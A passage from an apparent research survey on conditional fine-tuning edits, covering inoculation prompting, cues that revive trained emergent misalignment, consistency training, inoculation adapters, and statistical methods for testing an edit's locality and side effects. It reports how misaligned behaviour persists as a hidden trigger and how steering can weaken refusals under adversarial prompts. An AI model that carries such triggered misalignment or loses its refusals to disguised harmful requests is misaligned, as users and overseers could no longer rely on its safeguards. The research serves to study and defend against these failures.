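In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 on about 10,000 answers that were both French and playful, treating French as the wanted trait. They put the same sentence before every request, and it was unrelated to language or tone, such as a fact about a metal. When they tested the model without the sentence, one or both traits were weaker. A fixed inoculation prompt against playfulness also suppressed the French.

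Varying the wording reduces this effect. With thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, most of the French came back and playfulness rose only slightly. Rephrasing worked less well in other experiments. When the training data were insecure code, it restored the emergent misalignment along with everything else. This makes sense if the fixed wording was mainly what had confined the trained behavior.

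A developer cannot reliably confine a disposition by attaching an arbitrary sentence to the training data. When Riché and Warncke trained a model to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capitals, using irrelevant prompts in training made both traits stronger on ordinary requests without the prompt. Most of their results come from a single training run per condition.

The effect can also arise by accident. Training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with a generic one about being a helpful assistant noticeably lowered emergent misalignment. A developer who trains a candour edit under one standard prompt and ships the product with another might therefore find the reviews less candid than expected. This would be a missed activation, caused by a training prompt that the developer had not intended as a condition.

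### A token with no earlier meaning

Ordinary words already have associations, which may be why honest or humorous prompts can revive a trait. O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the invented token described earlier. A new token has no associations, so they created some with about 300 million tokens of documents about a special quarantine mode.

The boundary still leaked. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers under four system prompts, none of which contained the token.

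| System prompt | Risky-advice questions | Broader misalignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 21 | 17 |
| Mentions a sandbox | 38 | 27 |
| Mentions a simulation | 43 | 33 |
| Mentions quarantine | 51 | 37 |

Before the model learned to give risky advice, the rates under all four prompts were 0 and 2 percent, so the prompts did not cause the behaviour on their own. The most likely explanation is that the model attached the behaviour to the familiar ideas of isolation and testing as well as to the new token, because the documents had to use those ideas to explain it. In separate reinforcement learning runs, models trained this way described their own state using forms of the word "quarantine". Misaligned answers often persisted when a synonym replaced the token or when the prompt containing it was negated.

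In a separate series of runs, misalignment on the risky-advice questions fell to 26 percent with 300 million tokens of documents but rose again to 38 percent with 1.8 billion. The researchers suspect that, in such quantities, the examples of bad behaviour influenced the model more than the statements restricting it. The method didn't work consistently on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 paraphrases of the prompt, did better on the risky-advice questions and about as well on the broader tests.

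In a control experiment, the researchers used the same system prompts without the special documents or the new token, and misalignment didn't fall. Here a recurring but meaningless phrase had no confining effect, whereas Riché and Warncke found that an irrelevant sentence could have a substantial one. Documents that linked the token to a harmless habit, such as relating every request to baking, reduced misalignment modestly, by less than the special documents did.

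### Predicting which prompts revive a trait

As noted earlier, a prompt's wording is a poor guide to how strongly it will revive a trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* instead compares the state a prompt induces in the fine-tuned model with the model's average state on its training examples:

similarity of prompt t = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

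where h(q, t) is the hidden state at the last token before the answer begins, and μ is the average of that state over the inoculated training examples. Averaging over many questions reduces the influence of any one of them. The researchers used separate questions to measure how often each prompt brought the trait back.

Inoculated versions of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the training prompt restored. The table gives the average rank correlation between prompts' similarity scores and the rates at which they revived the trait. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the prompts by similarity score gave the same order as ranking them by how often they revived the trait.

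| Trait and model | Hidden-state similarity | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A separate language model scored similarity of meaning. The scores correlated negatively for capitals, probably because prompts that forbid capitals closely resemble the training prompt but may well have prevented capitals. If so, opposite prompts worked normally in this experiment, unlike in the role-play experiment, and hidden states could be used to distinguish the two cases.

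The hidden-state figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation. Some of their prompts also asked for bad advice outright, so the score partly predicts obedience. The method is still a practical way for a developer to search for near misses. She could write several hundred harmless prompts, rank them by similarity to the training examples and read the answers to the top few dozen. This requires access to the model's activations, which a company that fine-tunes through another developer's API usually lacks.

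### Training the cue away

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, offer a direct reply to the finding that inoculation leaves a trigger behind. Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to two versions of an input. They started with an inoculated model and collected 200 of its answers with no system prompt, when it behaved well. They then restored the inoculation prompt and trained the model to give those same answers:

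loss = −average of log p(yₖ | inoculation prompt, question, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer it gave without the prompt. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give its ordinary answer despite the prompt.

One pass through these examples reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 96 to 100 percent in three models inoculated against dangerous advice about extreme sports. With the prompt restored, the rate was between 28.9 and 40.4 percent before this training and close to zero afterwards. Training on 200 general instructions instead lowered the rate only partly, so the improvement didn't come just from further fine-tuning.

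The effect extended beyond the exact wording when Gautam and colleagues tried 17 other prompts, including paraphrases and descriptions of a persona that never named the trait. After sports training, none of the paraphrases or persona prompts produced more than 3 percent misaligned answers. Except for the prompt that most openly called for malice, every prompt produced at most 4 percent with medical data and 2 percent with financial data. That exception is less troubling than a reaction to a harmless cue would be, because the model was following an instruction to misbehave.

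A developer who wants a conditional edit can't use this recipe unchanged, because it removes the behaviour from the context in which the model learned it. If the edit made the model candid in code review, the recipe would remove that candour. The developer could adapt it by training for consistency only on near misses, using the original model's answers as the target, while continuing to train on candid reviews. Gautam and colleagues did not test this. Because their correction generalised so easily to paraphrases, it might also spread from near misses to the target class and cause missed activations.

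In another experiment, they found that such corrections can have odd effects in other contexts. They trained Gemma 3 to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, then tested it with biographical facts designed to draw it into the persona of a notorious figure. The average safety rating of its answers rose from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after it.

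Developers can also try to avoid creating a trigger. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the inoculation prompt with a LoRA adapter. They first train this adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The researchers then discard the first adapter, so nothing a user types can restore it.

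Researchers compared inoculation prompting with the adapter in three experiments. After inoculation prompting, prompts could still trigger the trait if they negated the original prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its key words or just mentioned the subject of the training data. The adapter left no new triggers of these kinds. An automated search for harmful answers also found none, though the researchers call this weak evidence. Two variants that learned when to apply the adapter kept more of the wanted trait but left some triggers.

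A developer could reverse this method by keeping the first adapter and attaching it only for inputs in the target class. A detector would then control when the adapter is attached at run time, and the detector's errors would replace those of a trained condition.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a smaller result in GPT-4.1, where mixing self-report examples into inoculated training data reduced the transfer of misalignment to related prompts.

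### How far this applies to deliberate edits

Most of these researchers wanted to remove a trait, and any condition the model learned was a by-product, so they had little reason to collect examples that would make the condition precise. The insecure code differed from the benign chat in subject, format and purpose, and the model could have used any of these to tell them apart. A developer who wants candour only in code review can train a more precise condition by including ordinary answers to beginners' programming questions, comments on spreadsheets and feedback on essays. The leakage in the experiments above is therefore a poor estimate of how much a carefully trained edit would leak.

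The behaviour's harmfulness may also have made the problem worse. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well when a model already strongly associates the trained behaviour with being a bad character. Candour presumably has a weaker association with being a bad character, though it may have some association with rudeness. But the experiments with French, capitals and playfulness show that harmless traits can also become conditional on incidental cues.

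The counterexamples from Dymkiewicz and colleagues come closest to training on near misses. They pair clean answers with neutral prompts, unrelated statements, and prompts that contradict the inoculation prompt. Leakage also fell on kinds of prompt absent from training. Variety seems to matter, because in the experiment on poetic style, pairing all the clean answers with one standard prompt produced more leakage than ordinary inoculation, and switching to varied prompts reduced it again.

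Their password experiment came even closer to a sharp condition, because the trait was supposed to appear only when the prompt contained both the inoculation prompt and the correct password. The trait was much weaker with either one alone than with both. But these near misses were all variations on a system prompt. For an edit limited to a topic, the near misses are users' own requests, which vary far more. The best evidence on those is from Yunis and colleagues' summarisation tests, in which fine-tuning needed the near misses in its training data.

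Dymkiewicz and colleagues also measured the effect of sorting examples incorrectly. Putting answers that showed the trait among the supposedly clean ones raised leakage substantially. Putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt had little effect on leakage but weakened the trait under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the share of clean answers. For the candour edit, a blunt answer misplaced among the out-of-class examples is therefore likely to harm locality more than a hedged review misplaced in the target class. A developer who can't tell whether an answer is candid should probably exclude it from the out-of-class set.

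## How to measure locality for a conditional edit

Suppose a developer wants a general assistant to be more cautious on medication questions but unchanged elsewhere. To test the edit, she needs a definition of caution that a scorer can apply to answers on any subject. She might count an answer as cautious if the model tells the user to check with a qualified person before acting, or withholds a specific recommendation. She also needs to define the target class without mentioning caution, for example as "questions whose answer could change how somebody takes a medicine". That class includes "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" but not "How does ibuprofen reduce swelling?"

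### Five sets of prompts

| Set | Example | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| In class | "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" | Missed activation |
| Near misses | "Is it safe to run on a sprained ankle?" | False activation |
| Distant topics | "Should I fix my mortgage rate for five years?" | Spread |
| Shared wording or format only | "Can I take a folding bike with a pushchair on this train?" | False activation through an accidental cue |
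| Conversations | A user plans a hike, asks which painkiller to pack, then asks about boots | An edit that starts late or doesn't stop |

Every out-of-class prompt should allow either a cautious or a direct answer. The mortgage question does, because a model might recommend a fixed rate or tell the user to see an adviser. Questions about capital cities don't, so including them would only inflate the locality score.

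Near misses should resemble the class in different ways, since SERAC handled questions about a neighbouring subject but failed on questions about the same subject. Some can mention a medicine without being about how to take it. Others can be requests for a health decision that involves no medicine, or for the dose of something else, such as fertiliser for a lemon tree.

The wording set depends on how the developer made the edit. If most of her training examples began with "Can I take", or came with a particular system prompt, the set should include questions on other subjects that share those features. She can write two versions of each question, with and without the feature, as in the experiment with fish and the sea.

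For conversations, she should score every turn separately. If both models receive the same transcript, written by the original model, any difference in the answer about boots comes from the edit acting on that turn. If each model continues its own conversation, the difference also includes any tone carried over from the painkiller answer. Running both versions would show how much of the leakage comes from the edit still being active, which a better gate could fix, and how much comes from the model imitating its earlier answers. This test is especially important for a gate like CAST's, which stays open once it has opened.

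### The change in trait rate

Let r(x) be the share of sampled answers to prompt x that count as cautious. For a prompt set S,

change in trait rate on S = average over x in S of [r_edited(x) − r_original(x)]

The change should be large and positive on the in-class set and close to zero on the others. Here are some invented results, in percent:

| Set | Original model | Edited model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
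| In class | 40 | 85 | +45 |
| Near misses | 35 | 50 | +15 |
| Distant topics | 20 | 21 | +1 |
| Shared wording | 10 | 18 | +8 |

The rate of caution on the shared-wording prompts nearly doubled after the edit. It is still the lowest rate in the edited model, so a developer who compared it only with the rate on the in-class prompts would think the edit was well contained. The rate on the distant topics is slightly higher, but nearly all of that caution was there before the edit. Comparing OpenAI's goblin mentions across personalities after training was misleading for the same reason.

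The formula compares the models question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this because it reduces the variance of the estimate. If both models answer mortgage questions more cautiously than questions about trains, that shared effect largely cancels when their scores are subtracted.

Sampling produces differences even when the model hasn't changed. If an unedited model answers a question cautiously half the time, two batches of 20 answers will typically differ by about 13 percentage points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore starts with a null test, comparing two independent samples from the same model. The average difference should be zero, and the spread of the differences shows how large a change chance alone can produce.

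More answers to the same question help only up to a point. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for model evaluations, warns that treating repeated answers to one question as independent understates the error. Paraphrases have the same problem. For each of two dispositions, Kaplan wrote 30 questions with six paraphrases each, but treated the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as the independent units. Most of the noise in his tests came from the models' own variability rather than from the AI judge that scored the answers, so new questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. A judge that is consistently too strict does little harm, because its strictness affects both models' scores.

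An average change of zero can also hide changes that cancel out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and in 145 of them the accuracy was exactly the same. Yet in half of those 145, more than 7 percent of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the worst case, 17.17 percent changed from right to wrong and 17.17 percent from wrong to right. A caution edit could similarly make a model more careful about sprained ankles and less careful about burns. The developer should report rises and falls separately, and compare each with its level in the null test.

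Kaplan also found that a model's settings can hide a change in its behaviour. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. With reasoning on, the model's behaviour looked the same as that of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A developer who tests a caution edit only with reasoning on might therefore miss spread that users will see in a faster, cheaper mode.

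### When KL divergence is the better measure

The trait rate measures only caution. If the developer has promised that the model will behave exactly as before outside the class, she needs a measure that responds to any change, such as KL divergence. It is also better for rare behaviour. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent by counting would take thousands of answers, but KL divergence uses the models' probabilities directly and can register the shift before it appears in any sampled text. It also provides a simple check on a run-time gate. On a prompt where the gate stays closed throughout, the divergence should be zero apart from rounding error, and anything larger suggests a software fault.

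To calculate it, the developer gives both models the same prompt and the same answer, usually one written by the original model, and compares the probabilities they predict at each token. Many commercial APIs don't provide these probabilities in full. The developer also can't tell from the result whether the edited model has added a warning or merely prefers "begin" to "start", so the trait rate is the better measure of whether caution has leaked.

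KL values from different prompt sets are hard to compare. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals and counted how often the most probable next token changed. The number of changes grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, but the constant linking them varied fourfold between models and texts. KL is averaged over all the tokens in a text, so a few large differences can dominate it. A divergence of 0.02 on mortgage questions and 0.04 on near misses therefore doesn't mean that the near misses changed twice as much, or even that they changed more.

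Felicio found a steadier measure in total variation:

total variation = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation is 0.3 in the earlier example, where the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and that of "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Averaged over a text, total variation was close to the share of positions where the top token changed, with a median ratio of 1.05. These models had reduced precision or had weights removed, which may not resemble a deliberate edit, but the objection to comparing KL averages across texts should apply to edits too.

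### Weighting the changes by traffic

A prompt set's share of the test says nothing about its share of real use, and this can reverse the impression that a result gives. In Lee and colleagues' test, CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusals from 19.3 to 83.3 percent on harmful prompts and from 1.0 to 2.4 percent on harmless ones. That looks like an excellent gate. But suppose 1 percent of real requests are harmful, and that requests of both kinds resemble the test prompts. The added refusals, as a percentage of all traffic, are then

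on harmful requests: 0.01 × (83.3 − 19.3) = 0.64 points

on harmless requests: 0.99 × (2.4 − 1.0) ≈ 1.39 points

unwanted share: 1.39 ÷ (0.64 + 1.39) ≈ 68 percent

Out of 10,000 requests, the edit adds about 64 refusals that the developer wanted and 139 that she didn't. The two numbers would be equal if about 2.1 percent of requests were harmful. If 10 percent were harmful, the unwanted share of the added refusals would fall to about 16 percent.

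The estimate is rough because the harmless set had 500 prompts. Refusals rose from 5 to 12 (1.0 to 2.4 percent), so a handful of different answers would have changed the result a lot. We also can't judge from this calculation whether the edit is worthwhile, since one harmful answer may matter more than two needless refusals.

The caution edit has the same difficulty. If 2 percent of requests concern medication and caution on them rises by 45 points, the edit adds 0.9 points of wanted caution averaged across all requests. A one-point rise on the other 98 percent adds 0.98 points of unwanted caution. More than half of the new warnings would then go to people who hadn't asked about medicines, even though the distant topics in the invented results looked almost unchanged.

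### When a test finds no failures

A developer with a good gate may see no failures. The clearest event to count is the gate opening on an out-of-class prompt, because it either opens or doesn't. Cautious answers are a less clear measure because the original model already gives some.

If the gate opens on a proportion p of such prompts, the chance that it stays closed on n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact solution for clinical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event:

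upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Prompts with no failures | 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.994% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% |

So if the gate stays closed on 300 prompts, it may still open on nearly 1 percent of such requests. With a million out-of-class requests a day, it could open wrongly up to about 10,000 times daily. If it stays closed on 3,000 prompts, that figure drops to about 1,000. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial saw no harm, and the same caution applies here. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests of AI models and finds that ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent takes 299 prompts.

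The bound assumes that the prompts are independent and drawn from the kind of requests it describes. Ten paraphrases each of 300 questions make 3,000 prompts, but if the gate treats all paraphrases of a question alike, the bound stays near 1 percent, as it would for 300 prompts. Testing 3,000 questions about mortgages and recipes without a failure also provides no bound for questions about sprained ankles.

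Better prompts can be more informative than additional ones. Kaur compares how likely a bad model and an acceptable one are to fail a test. If the bad model would fail a single trial 90 percent of the time and the acceptable one 10 percent, passing that trial is as informative as passing about 4,400 prompts that the two models fail 0.1 and 0.05 percent of the time. This is a good reason to put effort into near misses, because a sloppy gate will open on many of them and a precise gate on few, while both will probably stay closed for the mortgage question. A near miss so close to the class that any gate would open on it is much less useful, because it doesn't distinguish a sloppy gate from a precise one.

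### Failures confined to one region

Suppose the out-of-class test has 2,850 prompts on distant topics and 150 near misses, and the edit changes the answers to 60 of the near misses and nothing else. Overall, 2 percent of answers have changed, which most developers would accept, but people who ask questions like the near misses would see 40 percent of answers change. The developer could also lower the overall rate to about 0.2 percent without changing the model, by testing ten times as many distant prompts.

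The average weights the failure rate for each kind of prompt by the number of prompts of that kind, but a fault in a gate or a trained condition tends to affect inputs that share some feature, such as the near misses that CAST made Llama refuse. Weighting by traffic doesn't solve this either, because a small group of users may receive nearly all of the failures.

The developer should therefore report each set separately, with its zero-event bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the 3/n rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. A tight bound for each set requires a larger test. If 300 clean prompts are divided equally among five sets, each set has 60 prompts and a bound of about 5 percent, compared with 1 percent for all 300 together.

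Some failures will occur on kinds of prompts that nobody thought to make a test set for. To find them, the developer can group the out-of-class prompts by subject or hidden state and look for groups with unusually large changes. If she examines fifty groups, a few will look bad by chance, so she should write new prompts for the worst ones and test again. Kaplan did something similar after a preliminary run on seven dispositions, in which his overall score didn't change but self-interest and acceptance of oversight clearly did. He wrote new questions for those two dispositions and based his reported results on the new questions.

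### Side effects while the gate is open

The prompt sets so far test the first three premises behind a conditional edit. The fourth premise is that only the intended disposition changes inside the class. Testing it requires measuring other behaviours on in-class prompts. The best evidence on such side effects comes from edits that researchers applied to every input, without a gate to limit them to one class. This evidence is therefore relevant to what could happen while a gate is open, including when it has opened by mistake.

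Goyal and Daumé propose tests for general specificity (fluency and unrelated abilities), control specificity (behaviour closely related to the target) and robust specificity (the same related behaviour when the inputs shift, for example to adversarial prompts). For each, they subtract the original model's score from the steered model's.

Their main edit was meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They used five methods to build steering vectors for four models with two to eight billion parameters. In the main experiment, they also took harmful requests into account when building the vectors, to protect the refusals the models should give. The table shows the range of changes across the five methods in Llama 3.1 8B. The best possible score on each measure is 1.

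| Measure | Original | Change after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | 0.84 | +0.04 to +0.10 |
| General: MMLU | 0.55 | −0.08 to +0.03 |
| General: school mathematics | 0.45 | +0.02 to +0.06 |
| Control: safe response to harmful requests | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 |
| Robust: the same with adversarial prompts | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |

The ordinary checks found no statistically significant harm except one method's drop of 0.10 on plain harmful requests. But the model lost 35 to 55 percent of its original resistance to adversarial prompts. The other three models lost between 0.05 and 0.18. Each robustness score is based on 2,500 prompts, but these are far from independent because they combine 100 harmful requests with 25 adversarial prompts.

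A second edit, unrelated to refusal, gave a similar result. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned. Llama's accuracy with no passage hardly changed, but its accuracy with an irrelevant passage fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

To explain the loss of resistance, the researchers looked at the models' hidden states. Harmful requests in adversarial form lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that encouraged answers to harmless requests also encouraged answers to these. A gate that reads the same hidden states could also easily misclassify a disguised harmful request as harmless and open, so it might fail on the inputs where the steering does the most damage.

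Edits to traits with no obvious link to refusal can also change how often a model refuses. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. The rate usually moved by less than 15 percentage points without adversarial prompts, but with them it rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the trait. One vector that made models safer under adversarial prompts also made them refuse many more harmless questions, a side effect that developers should worry about when making a caution edit.

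For now, a low cosine similarity between a trait vector and the model's refusal direction does not remove the need to test refusals directly. Li and colleagues found that in five of their six models, this similarity explained at least 85 percent of the variation in how steering changed the success of one type of adversarial prompt. But removing the part of each vector that pointed along the refusal direction reduced the changes they saw by only 11 to 25 percent on average. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between similarity and the measured effect on refusal. Both results may be correct, because the two studies had only one model in common, Qwen2.5 7B, and Ong and colleagues scored refusal on ordinary and borderline requests.

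In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) audited preventative steering, which adds a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Kaczér and colleagues did this with their "evil" vector. At each steering strength, Tang and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU and safety with several benchmarks, including HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table shows how often HarmBench requests succeeded after training on data that encouraged hallucination.

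| Model | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 points as the strength changed, so it did not reveal these shifts of 39 to 85 points. The score for how strongly the answers showed hallucination stayed at 70 percent or above in every model, so the vector affected refusal more than the trait it was meant to change. The side effect was welcome here, but the column without steering describes models after the fine-tuning, which seems to have reduced their refusals considerably. Much of the improvement may have been a return towards the original model's behaviour, so a locality test would need that model as its baseline.

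With a sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and the benchmarks disagreed. In Qwen2.5 14B, success on HarmBench began and ended at 48 percent, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 percent. A developer who had used only HarmBench would have reported no change. Each result comes from one run and has no confidence interval, so the smaller differences could be noise.

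Side effects also depend on the strength of the steering. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. As the steering grew stronger, trait scores rose until a moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Pushing too hard for caution could therefore produce rambling answers that aren't cautious either. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, also found that the intended effect and the side effects generally grew together. In languages other than English, steering often kept its intended effect but did more harm to fluency and relevance. None of the activation steering methods they tested had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also having greater side effects. A developer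 with a reliable gate should therefore try using it to insert an instruction before using it to add a vector.

For the medication edit, general specificity would mean that the assistant's answers stay fluent, relevant and factually correct. Questions about drug interactions are a better test of its knowledge than MMLU as a whole, because the edit acts on them. Control specificity could mean that the assistant still states the standard dose of a common painkiller when asked, and still tells someone who describes an overdose to call for help at once. A more cautious model might add so many warnings that either answer is hard to find. Robust specificity would require the same behaviour under adversarial prompts, and the edited model would also have to refuse harmful requests that mention a medicine, as the original model does. Among the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured, the most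 common pattern was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, so answer length is an easy first check.
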